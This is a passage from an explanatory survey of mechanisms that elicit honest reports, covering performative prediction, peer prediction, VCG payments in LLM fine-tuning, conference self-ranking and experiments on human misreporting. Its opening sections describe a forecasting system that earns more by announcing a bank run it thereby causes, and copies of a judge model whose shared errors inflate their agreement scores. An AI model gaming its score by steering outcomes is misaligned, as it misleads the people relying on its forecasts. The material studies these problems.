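A forecast is honest if $f(r)=r$, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. The quadratic score rewards a different forecast.

| Forecast of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.910 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.760 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.910 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.946 |

The forecaster earns most by announcing a certain run, which overstates the danger and brings it about.

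The geometry of proper scores explains this. The forecaster expects $G(r)+G'(r)\,(f(r)-r)$. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression is zero there, so

$$r-f(r)=f'(r)\,\frac{G'(r)}{G''(r)}.$$

For the quadratic score, the right side is $f'(r)(r-\tfrac12)$, so the forecast is honest only if a small change in it would not affect the event's probability, or if that probability is exactly $\tfrac12$. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for smooth influences drawn at random under mild conditions, the best forecast is almost never honest, whichever smooth proper score the learner uses.

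With two outcomes, the learner can make the error arbitrarily small by choosing $G(r)=e^{kr}$. The ratio $G'/G''$ is then $1/k$, so the error is at most $L/k$ when the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L$. But accuracy then matters far more for some forecasts than for others. To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point when $L$ is 1/2, the learner needs $k=50$, and the same small misreport then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much at 2/3 as at 1/2. A model trained on such a score might learn to predict well only at high probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper score with this kind of guarantee makes accuracy matter exponentially more for some forecasts than for others.

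With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small, however little the forecast influences the outcome. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) identifies a simple class of scores that deters manipulation, but only for two outcomes and particular kinds of influence.

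Another remedy is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. If the newspaper retrains its system each week to fit the previous week's outcomes, the system never gains by changing those outcomes. Its forecasts settle at 10% if they start below 60%, and at 90% if they start above. Both forecasts are honest, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to fail. Prediction markets with many small traders also come close to honest forecasts, because no trader has much influence.

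Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, consider forecasts of what will happen under each possible response. If officials impose distancing whenever someone predicts an epidemic, and distancing always prevents it, no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can still correctly predict that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it.

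Ordinary proper scores still fail here, because the forecaster can influence which prediction gets tested. Suppose treatment A works 60% of the time and treatment B 10%, and a hospital uses whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital chooses A and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.76. If the forecaster instead claims that A works 5% of the time, the hospital chooses B and the expected score rises to 0.91, because the false forecast for A is never tested. The hospital can prevent this by sometimes choosing at random and adjusting the scores for how often it tests each forecast. Boeken and colleagues instead tie the forecaster's pay to how well the decision turns out and add a small proper score.

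They also propose scoring forecasts with an unbiased estimate of the gap between forecast and reality. For example, if the learner can observe two independent outcomes $x_1$ and $x_2$ under the same forecast, the product $(r-x_1)(r-x_2)$ averages exactly $(r-f(r))^2$. Subtracting this product from the payment rewards only honesty, because making the outcome more predictable no longer raises the score.

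### When nobody can check the answer

Often the learner never observes an outcome to check reports against. Suppose one chatbot answer in five contains an error. Raters notice an error in 60% of the flawed answers and think they see one in 10% of the sound answers. A rater who sees an error should then put the chance that the answer is flawed at 60%, but the chance that a second rater also sees an error at only 40%. If the learner pays 1 for agreement and the second rater reports honestly, the first rater expects 0.4 from saying "flawed" and 0.6 from saying "sound", so they say "sound" even though they think the answer is probably flawed.

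*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced, scores a report by how well it helps to predict other parties' reports. The learner turns the first rater's label into a forecast of the second rater's label. If the first rater says "flawed", the learner forecasts a 40% chance that the second will also say "flawed", and if the first says "sound", it forecasts 15%. It then applies a proper score to the forecast, using the second rater's label as the outcome. The rater who sees an error believes there is a 40% chance that the second rater will say "flawed", and so expects a score of 0.76 from saying "flawed" and 0.70 from saying "sound".

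Honesty is best only if the second rater is honest too. If both raters always say "sound" without reading anything, each earns 0.98, compared with an average of 0.85 when both are honest. Neither can earn more by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a later version in which the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. But the learner must still know in advance how often answers are flawed and how often raters notice.

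*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways around this requirement. The first is to ask the raters, as in Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, where each rater gives a label and predicts what share of the others will choose each label. The rater's score for a label is the logarithm of the label's actual share divided by the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so labels that are more common than people predicted score well. The rater also receives a logarithmic score for the predictions.

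In a large pool of honest raters, 60% call a flawed answer "flawed", but their average prediction is that only 27% will. Each rater then earns 0.80 for saying "flawed" or loses 0.54 for saying "sound". A rater who sees an error is not sure that the answer is flawed, but still expects to earn 0.28 by saying "flawed" and to lose 0.29 by saying "sound". The learner doesn't need to know the error rates, but the raters must share beliefs about them. The scheme also doesn't tie the labels to their meanings, so raters would earn exactly the same if they all swapped the words "flawed" and "sound".

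The second way is to have the raters label several similar items. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, the learner pays 1 when two raters agree on an item, and takes back 1 when the first rater's label on another item matches the second rater's label on a third. Honest raters agree 76% of the time on the same item and 68% on different items, so they earn 0.08 on average. Raters who always say "sound" match every time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

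Correlated Agreement extends the method to more than two labels by paying for any pair of labels that occurs together more often than chance. Shnayder and colleagues introduced it in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). They prove that honesty pays at least as much in equilibrium as any other strategy, and strictly more than strategies that ignore the items. The learner must know which pairs of labels are correlated or estimate this from many items. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) points out that honesty is strictly best only if no two labels have the same pattern of correlations. If "minor error" and "major error" tend to occur with each other but not with "sound", a rater loses nothing by reporting one as the other.

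*Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2018) applies peer prediction to people who supply data for a linear regression. The learner pays each person by a quadratic score, which compares the prediction implied by that person's number with an estimate from everyone else's data. In the main model, people's stake is their loss of privacy. The learner adds noise to the published result so that one person's number barely affects it. As more people take part, the privacy loss shrinks so fast that total payments can fall towards zero, provided there is no fixed cost per person.

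### Collusion and shared errors

These guarantees require that the raters have nothing to coordinate on except the quality they are supposed to judge. Suppose half of all answers are long, and both raters call exactly the long ones "flawed". They always agree when rating the same item and agree half the time when rating unrelated items, so each earns 0.5 under the method of Dasgupta and Ghosh, over six times as much as an honest rater. They can do this without talking to each other, since both can see the length.

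Copies of one model create the same problem without any dishonesty. Two identical judge models that always give the same label, and use the label "flawed" as often as the human raters, score 0.32. That is four times the score of two honest people with independent errors, though the models may be no more accurate than either person. Peer prediction rewards whatever the raters have in common, including their mistakes, so a high score is evidence of accuracy only if the raters' errors are independent.

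Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to language models, and a later section covers their experiments. They prove that honesty remains an approximate equilibrium even if models have different prior beliefs, so long as the pool is large and draws its members independently from one population. The size they require is at least

$$\frac{16V}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{V}{\epsilon}+\frac{a}{\delta}\right).$$

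Here $V$ is the sum of a limit on how informative one answer can be about another and a limit on how much the models' beliefs differ. The number of possible answers is $a$, $\epsilon$ is the gain from lying that the learner will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With four possible answers, $V=1$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 720 models that answer and 720 that predict. A smaller pool may work in practice, but copies of one model don't count as independent draws.

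### Payments when several parties train one model

Peer prediction cannot correct a labeler who wants a different chatbot. In the example from the first section, the first labeler lies to get the leaning answer instead of the balanced one, because the loss falls on the second labeler. The standard remedy in economics is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each party for the loss that its participation causes the others.

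If both labelers are honest, the learner picks the balanced answer. It would also pick that answer for the second labeler alone, so the first labeler causes no loss and pays nothing. If the first labeler lies and gets the leaning answer, the second labeler's value falls from 1/2 to 0, so the first must pay 1/2. His own value rises only from 1/2 to 3/4, so with the payment he is worse off lying than being honest.

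Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply this idea to groups that share a fine-tuning service, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. Training maximises the groups' total value minus a penalty for departing from the original model. Let $W_{-i}$ be this total without the value to group $i$. The group pays

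$$W_{-i}(\theta_{-i})-W_{-i}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the trained model and $\theta_{-i}$ is the model that training would have produced without the group's report. The group's report cannot affect the first term. Its value from the model minus its payment therefore equals the true total, up to a constant, and an honest report leads training to maximise exactly that.

Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, groups nearly always gain by lying. A group that prefers some answers to others, and sees some value in all of them, gains by understating the value of its least favourite, whatever other groups report. They also prove that for common penalties, the only other truthful schemes add an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. If errors distort each reported reward by at most $\epsilon$, a group of $w$ members can gain at most $2w\epsilon$ by misreporting its reward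 model.

Sun and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, with one group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted funny ones. Without payments, groups gained by overstating their size or exaggerating their differences, but with payments, honesty was best in every case. The theorem already guaranteed that honesty would be best with payments, because the learner chose the best of a fixed list of models. The test does show that simple lies can benefit a group when real reward models are used.

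Computing the payments takes an extra training run for every group. Sun and colleagues suggest using saved intermediate models or stopping the extra runs early. Using saved models can leave some lies profitable, while stopping early can make a payment negative.

The payments also do not stop collusion. Suppose two groups each gain 1 from a change that costs a third group 3. If everyone reports honestly, the change is rejected. If the first two each claim a gain of 4, the change goes ahead and neither pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have been enough to outweigh the third group's loss. Paid labelers might also object to being charged. In the example with two labelers, the honest second labeler has to pay 1/4, because the first would have got the leaning answer without her. A fixed wage could cover this charge without changing anyone's incentives.

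### Test items with known answers

Developers more often check paid labelers by mixing in test items with known answers. Suppose a labeler values the effort of careful work at 10 cents per item, careless labels are wrong half the time, and one item in twenty is a test. A careless labeler fails a test on one item in forty, so the penalty for failing must exceed \$4 to make care worthwhile.

With a penalty of \$4, a labeler who cannot recognise the tests expects to lose 20 cents by giving a false label. Anyone who gains more than that from lying will still lie. A labeler who can recognise the tests will answer those honestly and lie on the rest. For contested questions, developers also have no agreed answers to test with.

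Nor can developers plant test items among the questions that ordinary users ask. *Users as Annotators* therefore proposes showing users answers from two models of unequal quality. If attentive people prefer the stronger model with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ (0 for random clicking and 1 for full attention) chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

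When $\mu$ is 70%, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 1/2. The developer can then discard labels from inattentive users. This filters out careless users, but a user with a stake in the outcome can pass by choosing the stronger model on ordinary questions. It can also remove labels from careful users with unusual tastes.

### Authors who rank their own papers

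Researchers who submit several papers to a conference often know which is best, but they have an interest in overstating the quality of every one. Su (2022), in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, shows how a conference can use this knowledge without checking it. In the *Isotonic Mechanism*, an author ranks their papers before review. The conference then changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible, in total squared difference, to make them agree with the ranking. If reviewers give four papers 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author's ranking swaps the second and third, the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

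Su assumes that authors know the true order of their papers and that review errors follow the same distribution for every paper. Su also assumes that an author's payoff is the sum of a *convex* function of each adjusted score, so each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. Under these assumptions, an honest ranking gives the author the highest expected payoff. A false ranking tends to force more averaging, which pulls scores together, and authors with convex payoffs prefer scores that are far apart. Su also proves that if honesty must be the best strategy for every convex payoff, the conference can ask only for comparisons between an author's own papers. An author with a single paper has nothing to compare, so the conference has no useful question that the author is sure to have an incentive to answer honestly.

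The convexity condition fails for authors who care only about acceptance. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives the example of three papers with qualities of 2, −1 and −1 at a conference that accepts anything scoring 0 or more. With accurate reviews, an honest ranking gets one paper accepted. If the author ranks the best paper last, the three scores are averaged to 0 and all three papers are accepted. Noisy reviews make this riskier, because the average may fall below the cutoff. In simulations with two papers, *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) found that such authors still usually did better by ranking honestly, except when the papers differed greatly in quality.

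Payoffs may be closer to convex near the top, where one outstanding paper can make an author's reputation. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) applies the rankings to awards and shows that authors remain truthful under a weaker condition. Authors can also manipulate what they submit. *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (2021) warns that an author could add a poor paper and honestly rank it last. If reviewers happen to give the poor paper 6 and a better paper 5, both scores become 5.5, but if the poor paper gets a low score, the better paper's score stays the same.

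The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried the mechanism in 2023, when 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 submissions, knowing that the rankings would not affect decisions. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, took one review score for each paper, adjusted it using the rankings, and compared it with the average of the paper's other reviews. The adjustment reduced the squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how they combined rankings from co-authors. The rankings may also contain information that reviewers miss. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, found that authors' top-ranked papers later received twice as many citations as their lowest-ranked ones, although authors may do more to promote their favourites.

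These rankings came from people with nothing to gain by lying. Only 59.4% of surveyed authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. Su and colleagues note that people may have motives the theory doesn't cover, such as a professor who ranks a student's paper too high to help the student find a job. The method of combining rankings that reduced error most, a simple average over co-authors, is also not guaranteed to encourage truthful rankings in general.

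ICML's policy for 2026 nevertheless adopted the simple average, but limited what the rankings could do. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the conference would tell the area chairs, who oversee the reviews, roughly how far a paper's adjusted score was from its original score, but not in which direction. The chairs could then look again at the reviews or recruit another reviewer. This lowers the stakes, but it also changes authors' incentives. Su's theorem covers authors who want high adjusted scores. Under this policy, an author who expects all their papers to be rejected gains from any large discrepancy, because a second look can only help. Such an author may do best to submit the ranking that reviewers are most likely to contradict.

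*Rejoinder* (2026), by the researchers who ran the trials, acknowledges that real incentives may be more complex than their model. Su and colleagues had proposed a direct test in which a conference would use the rankings submitted by some randomly chosen authors in its decisions and ignore the rest.

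## Experiments with people who report to a learner or an authority

The theorems about honest reporting assume that people work out which report benefits them most and submit it. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people a reason to lie, or a payment meant to remove that reason, and comparing their reports with the truth. People pass up many lies that would benefit them, but they also submit false reports when the rules give them nothing to gain by lying.

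### Lies that nobody can detect

In a common laboratory task, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns money in proportion to it. The researcher can't tell whether any one person lied, but can detect lying across a large group by comparing the reports with how often each number should come up. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 studies and found that people lie far less than they would if they cared only about money.

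An earlier version of the paper (2016) gives details for 72 studies, with 32,503 participants in 43 countries. Participants averaged 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the average payoff from honest reports and 1 is the payoff when everyone claims the best result. If a die pays its number in dollars, honest people earn \$3.50 on average, people who always claim a six earn \$6, and a score of 0.22 corresponds to about \$4.04. Participants also reported fives more often than chance predicts, so some lied without claiming the best result.

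The amount at stake made little difference. The most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to \$50, and an extra dollar changed the average score by no more than 0.003. People also did not lie more when they repeated the task, up to 50 times in some studies.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with over 1,600 people to find out what keeps people from lying. In one, participants drew either a high-paying or a low-paying result from an urn. When the chance of the high-paying result rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied about a low-paying draw rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim of good luck raises less suspicion when good luck is common. People also lied less when the researchers could see the draw, even though lying carried no penalty. Of the 22 explanations that Abeler and colleagues compared, the ones that fit the data combine a dislike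 of lying with a dislike of being seen as a liar. By the same logic, people should find it easier to give a false five-star rating on a site where most ratings are five stars.

These participants reported to researchers, whereas labelers and app users usually report to software. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) cites an experiment in which people cheated more on a coin-tossing task when reporting to a machine than to a person. The die-rollers' pay didn't depend on what other participants reported, so the studies also can't show how people behave when a learner combines their reports with other people's.

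### Misreporting to a regression

Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2012), in *Strategic behavior in regressions*, put 96 students in Valencia into groups of eight for 48 rounds. In each round, every student had an income between 2 and 16 and a private "contribution", equal to the income plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Students could report any number from 0 to 24 as their contribution, and a learner fitted a line that predicted contributions from incomes. Each student earned 5 units minus the distance between their true contribution and the line's prediction for them. A unit was worth ten euro cents. Like the store managers in the section on learning rules, the students wanted the prediction for their own point to be right.

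For half the groups, a line was fitted to the reports by least squares. For the other half, it was fitted by the *resistant line* method, which is strategyproof. This method connects each of the three lowest-income students to each of the three highest-income students, and chooses among the nine slopes by taking medians. A student above the line who exaggerates upwards therefore does not move it.

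| | Least squares | Resistant line | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between report and truth | 2.79 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Slope of the fitted line | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Intercept of the fitted line | 1.45 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Average earnings per round | 2.91 | 3.26 | |

If everyone had been honest, least squares would have paid about 3.6 units a round, so lying cost each student about 0.7 units. The resistant line fits honest data less closely, but here it gave students better predictions because they lied less. The published version (2015) says only that students never earned less under the resistant line.

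Under least squares, the students still lied much less than was in their interest. For example, if a student has an income of 10 and a contribution of 12 and the others are honest, raising the report by 1 raises this student's prediction by only 0.13, so the best report is 24, the highest allowed. Across all the random errors, best responses to honest opponents at this income would have been between 6 and 7 units from the truth, but the students' actual reports were 2.5 units away.

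Students with an income of 16 lied most, by 4.2 units on average, even though they needed smaller lies because each unit moved their own prediction by 0.42. Perote and colleagues suggest that students expected others to manipulate the line. The limits on reports may also have contributed to the bias, because students with an income of 2 had much more room to exaggerate upwards than downwards and those with an income of 16 had more room downwards, so exaggeration tended to flatten the line.

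Under the resistant line, reports were still 1.32 units from the truth, although no student could gain by lying. These errors roughly cancelled, so the fitted line stayed close to the true one. The instructions may account for some of the difference between the two rules. The least-squares instructions included two worked examples of profitable lies, one of which raised a student's payoff from 0.7 to 3.9. The experiment therefore measures what people do after being shown that lying can raise their payoff. It also doesn't test how people would report to a learner if they cared about the whole line instead of one point on it.

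### People who know they are training an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool tested whether people would give up money to influence a model. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither gets anything. Accepting any positive offer therefore earns more than rejecting it, but people often turn down offers they consider unfair.

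In the first experiment of a 2023 paper, 213 people recruited online accepted or rejected 24 offers of between \$1 and \$6 out of \$10. The researchers told about half of them that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session. This group rejected low offers (\$3 or less) more often than the control group did, but the two groups treated higher offers alike. In a second experiment, people also rejected unfair offers more often when they were training an AI that only other participants would meet.

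Their follow-up, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), reports five experiments with the same pattern. Participants also returned for another session, where they were told that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not. Telling people that training is over may therefore not be enough for a developer who wants to learn how they ordinarily choose.

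The sacrifice was tiny, at least in the first experiment. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a \$3 offer had a 1 in 24 chance of costing them 15 cents, an average of less than a cent. Their motives are also unclear. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the researchers did not ask about them, and Kool suggests that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all. In the 2023 experiment, the training group also saw a picture of a webcam on every round, as a reminder that an AI was learning from them. Some may have changed their behavior because they felt watched, which also made people more honest in the work of Abeler and colleagues.

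Whether the extra rejections count as misreporting depends on what the learner wants to know. They are misleading evidence of how people split money when nobody is learning from them, but they may be better evidence of how people think an AI should split it.

### When explaining the payment makes reports worse

The quadratic score from the previous section rewards honesty only if forecasters want the highest average payment. A forecaster who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to 50%, because the payment then varies less. The *binarized scoring rule* avoids this problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. If someone states a probability $q$ for an event, their chance of winning is

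$$1-(1-q)^2 \text{ if the event happens, and } 1-q^2 \text{ if it doesn't.}$$

Honesty gives the best overall chance of winning, so it is best for anyone who prefers a better chance of the prize, however they feel about risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the rule on students in Pittsburgh with a prize of \$8. They told each student the true probability of an event, such as an 80% chance that a computer would pick the red urn, and then asked the student to report that probability. They also told everyone that the most accurate report would give the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 students differed in what else they knew about the payment.

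| What students knew about the payment | False reports | False reports when the true probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A description in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The chance of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Showing students the chance of winning for every report nearly doubled the rate of false reports. When the true probability was not 50%, most of their errors moved the report towards 50%. If the true probability of red is 80%, a student who reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% lowers the first chance by 5 points, to 91%, and raises the second by 15 points, to 51%. Because red is four times as likely as blue, the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%, even though the gain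 looks larger than the loss.

Misunderstanding the rule in this way costs people only 8 cents on average. The calculator reduced false reports, but they were still more common than among students who never saw the numbers. When Danz and colleagues offered another 162 people the same lotteries without mentioning beliefs, most did not choose the one with the best overall chance.

Keeping the numbers secret is not a lasting solution. Another group started without the numbers, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

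The distortion can also change a study's conclusions. In an online experiment, 142 students estimated their chance of having come first out of four in an arithmetic contest. Among students who did not see the numbers, men put their chance 15 percentage points higher than women with similar results. Among those who saw them, the gap was only 4 points and not statistically significant. A learner with reports only from the second group would wrongly conclude that men and women were equally confident.

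None of these students gained from any particular conclusion, so the experiment shows how people misread a payment, not how they weigh it against an outside interest. It also doesn't show that paying for accuracy is useless, and Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people paid for accurate forecasts did better than people who weren't. They suggest asking for less precise reports so that the payment can be simpler, for example by asking which outcome is most likely and paying only if it happens. Their later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), concludes that the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports in practice.

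### Workers who agree on an uninformative answer

Under peer prediction, which scores people's reports against other people's reports, honesty is best only if the others are honest too. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people settle on honesty or something else. The study recruited 1,988 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

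The workers played children who visit a house on Halloween. One type of house gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other type 70% of the time, and both give out gummy bears otherwise. Each child secretly receives one kind of sweet and may claim to have received either. A clown pays each child based on everyone's claims. Groups of three or four workers played 20 or 30 rounds together. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier claims. Each worker earned \$1 plus their average payment per round.

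Gao and colleagues tested four payment rules, each of which made honesty an equilibrium. The first two paid a player for matching another player's claim. The other two compared each claim with those of all three other players, and paid less when everybody said the same thing than when everybody was honest.

| Rule | Payment if all are honest | Payment if all make the same claim | Games that ended in honest reporting |
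|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, M&M's pay more | \$0.91 | \$1.50 or \$1.20 | 5% or fewer |
| Matching, both pay the same | \$0.98 | \$1.50 | under 4% |
| Identical claims unstable | \$0.90 | \$0.80 | none |
| Identical claims pay very little | \$0.50 | \$0.15 | none |

Under the first rule, about 46% of games ended with every worker claiming M&M's in every round. When both sweets paid the same, 36% of games settled on gummy bears. Workers received gummy bears 55% of the time, and some said afterwards that they had used this to guess what the others would claim.

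Under the third and fourth rules, few groups coordinated, but the workers did not become honest either. More than half the workers under the third rule used a strategy close to answering at random, and about a quarter under the fourth were always claiming M&M's by the end.

Another 411 workers played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two thirds of them reported honestly in every round, compared with about 15% to 20% under the three peer-prediction rules for which Gao and colleagues give this figure. The payments meant to encourage honesty seem to have prompted workers to look for a better strategy, which workers on flat pay had no reason to do.

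These results are consistent with the theory, which says only that honesty is one of several equilibria, but they contradict the hope that people will settle on the honest one because it is the most natural. The comparison with flat pay has a weakness, because the workers on flat pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims. Gao and colleagues also made lying feel acceptable by telling players that they could claim either sweet and that the clown had no way to check.

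The sweet was also visible on the screen, so honesty took no effort. A labeler paid a flat rate to compare two long answers may click at random instead of reading them. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest that peer prediction suits tasks where an honest answer takes much more work than a strategic one. They tested only rules that score one item at a time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, described in the previous section, pays nothing to workers who always give the same answer, and this experiment can't show whether people would find other ways to coordinate under it.

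### Psychologists asked about their own conduct

The Bayesian truth serum has one well-known success in the field. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, asked over 2,000 psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had used various dubious methods. They told some respondents that honest answers would increase a donation to a charity of their choice, with the serum's formula setting the amount. The control group's donation did not depend on their answers.

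More psychologists admitted to dubious practices when honesty raised the donation, and the proportional increase was larger for practices they considered hard to defend. Admissions of falsifying data nearly tripled, from 0.6% to 1.7%. Admissions of leaving out some of a study's outcome measures, which many respondents found defensible, rose from 63.4% to 66.5%.

Since the researchers did not know who had done what, they had to assume that more admissions meant more honesty. This is plausible because few people would falsely admit to fraud, but a few careless answers can matter when admission rates are near 1%. John and colleagues also asked respondents how common each practice was and how honestly others would answer. For some practices, they inferred a prevalence approaching 100%.

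The psychologists had little chance to coordinate because they answered once and did not see anyone else's answers, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers had at least 20 rounds to learn what others were saying. The psychologists were also promised that honesty would pay, and probably few worked through the formula behind that promise, so they most resemble the students in Pittsburgh who knew only that accuracy pays best. The survey therefore can't show whether the serum's formula contributed to the effect or whether a believable promise would have had the same effect with a simpler formula.

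Lehman (2024) reviewed more than 25 schemes meant to reward honesty and found limited and generally weak evidence that they work, partly because most are too complicated to explain to participants. Lehman suggests that simple, intuitive schemes may be easier to test and apply.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the regulator required many industrial plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported the readings. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

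Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They kept the old system for about half the plants, chosen at random, and made several changes together for the rest. They assigned auditors to plants at random, so an auditor could no longer attract clients by being lenient. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so a plant could not withhold payment after a bad report. They also sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of each auditor's readings. These *back-checks* gave the regulator a ground truth for part of the data, and in the second year auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched it.

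Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors.

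The plants under the new system also reduced their emissions, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts. Better reports therefore changed the plants' behavior, presumably because the plants expected the regulator to act on them. Since the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would achieve alone.

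The auditors under the old system behaved much more like the self-interested parties of economic theory than the die-rollers did. They had far more to lose, since their living depended on their clients. Competition probably made this worse. A participant who rolls an honest two still takes part in the experiment, but an auditor who reports every violation may soon have no clients left. A market can therefore fill with dishonest reporters even if most people dislike lying. (Developers who choose and pay their own outside assessors create a similar conflict, which a later section examines.)

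### A rule that expects people to change their phone use

Duflo and colleagues changed what reporters had to gain. A learner can also allow in advance for how people will respond to its rule, as Jury does in strategic classification. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tried this with smartphone users in Kenya, where digital lenders use phone records to decide who gets a loan.

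Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers first paid randomly chosen people to change single habits, such as the number of texts they sent, and used the responses to estimate how hard each habit was to change. They then paid participants using formulas that predicted personal characteristics from phone use, so participants could earn more by using their phones differently. They showed the formulas to only some participants.

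Suppose a rule pays $\beta$ for each unit of a habit, and changing the habit by $z$ units costs a person $cz^2/2$. A person gains most by changing it by $\beta/c$. If $c$ is the same for everyone, every record moves by the same amount and the learner can subtract it. When $c$ varies between people, the learner can no longer tell who already had the habit and who finds it easy to fake. The manipulation-aware rule accounts for these responses before it is published, and relies less on habits that people can change easily.

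When participants could see the formula, the manipulation-aware rule predicted better than one fitted in the standard way, even though, as Jagadeesan and colleagues point out, individual participants responded erratically. A learner may therefore benefit from a rough model of how people respond even when few of them find their exact best response.

The experiment also gave the learner labels that nobody had a reason to falsify, which is the condition that the theorems on strategic classification need most. These labels, the characteristics that the rules predicted, came from a survey taken before any payment depended on the answers. However, participants earned only modest sums for changing their habits for a short time. Someone who wants a large loan might keep up the change for months or pay for advice on how to look creditworthy, in which case the experiment's estimates would overstate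 how hard it is for people to change their behavior.

### From small stakes to paid labelers

In these experiments, the theorems often predict which rule will produce more honest reports, but not how honest the reports will be. Students told smaller lies under least squares than was in their interest, and they misreported under the resistant line even though they had nothing to gain. For a learner, the direction of the errors can matter more than their number. Scattered errors left the resistant line almost unbiased, while in the work of Danz and colleagues, errors that tended towards 50% hid a real difference between men and women.

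Of the participants in these experiments, the Mechanical Turk workers most resemble paid labelers. Many of them stopped reporting honestly within 20 rounds, in games that typically lasted about five minutes. A labeler may judge hundreds of items a week, which leaves more time for the same change. Labelers seldom see each other's answers as they work, which makes coordination harder, but a developer that reports agreement scores gives them some of the same information. Workers on flat pay did report honestly, but this is limited reassurance because they could read the correct answer off the screen.

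The die-roll studies don't settle what labelers will do either. Larger rewards didn't increase lying in those studies, but the largest gain was \$50, while a labeler who fails too many checks can lose a regular income. If labelers believe that reviewers prefer certain answers, their position is closer to that of the Gujarat auditors, whose income depended on pleasing the people who hired them. When the label concerns a fact, a developer can use much the same remedies as in Gujarat, assigning reviewers at random and having an independent expert check a sample of the labels. When the label is a preference between two chatbot answers, a second opinion can't serve as a back-check, because an honest labeler may disagree with it.

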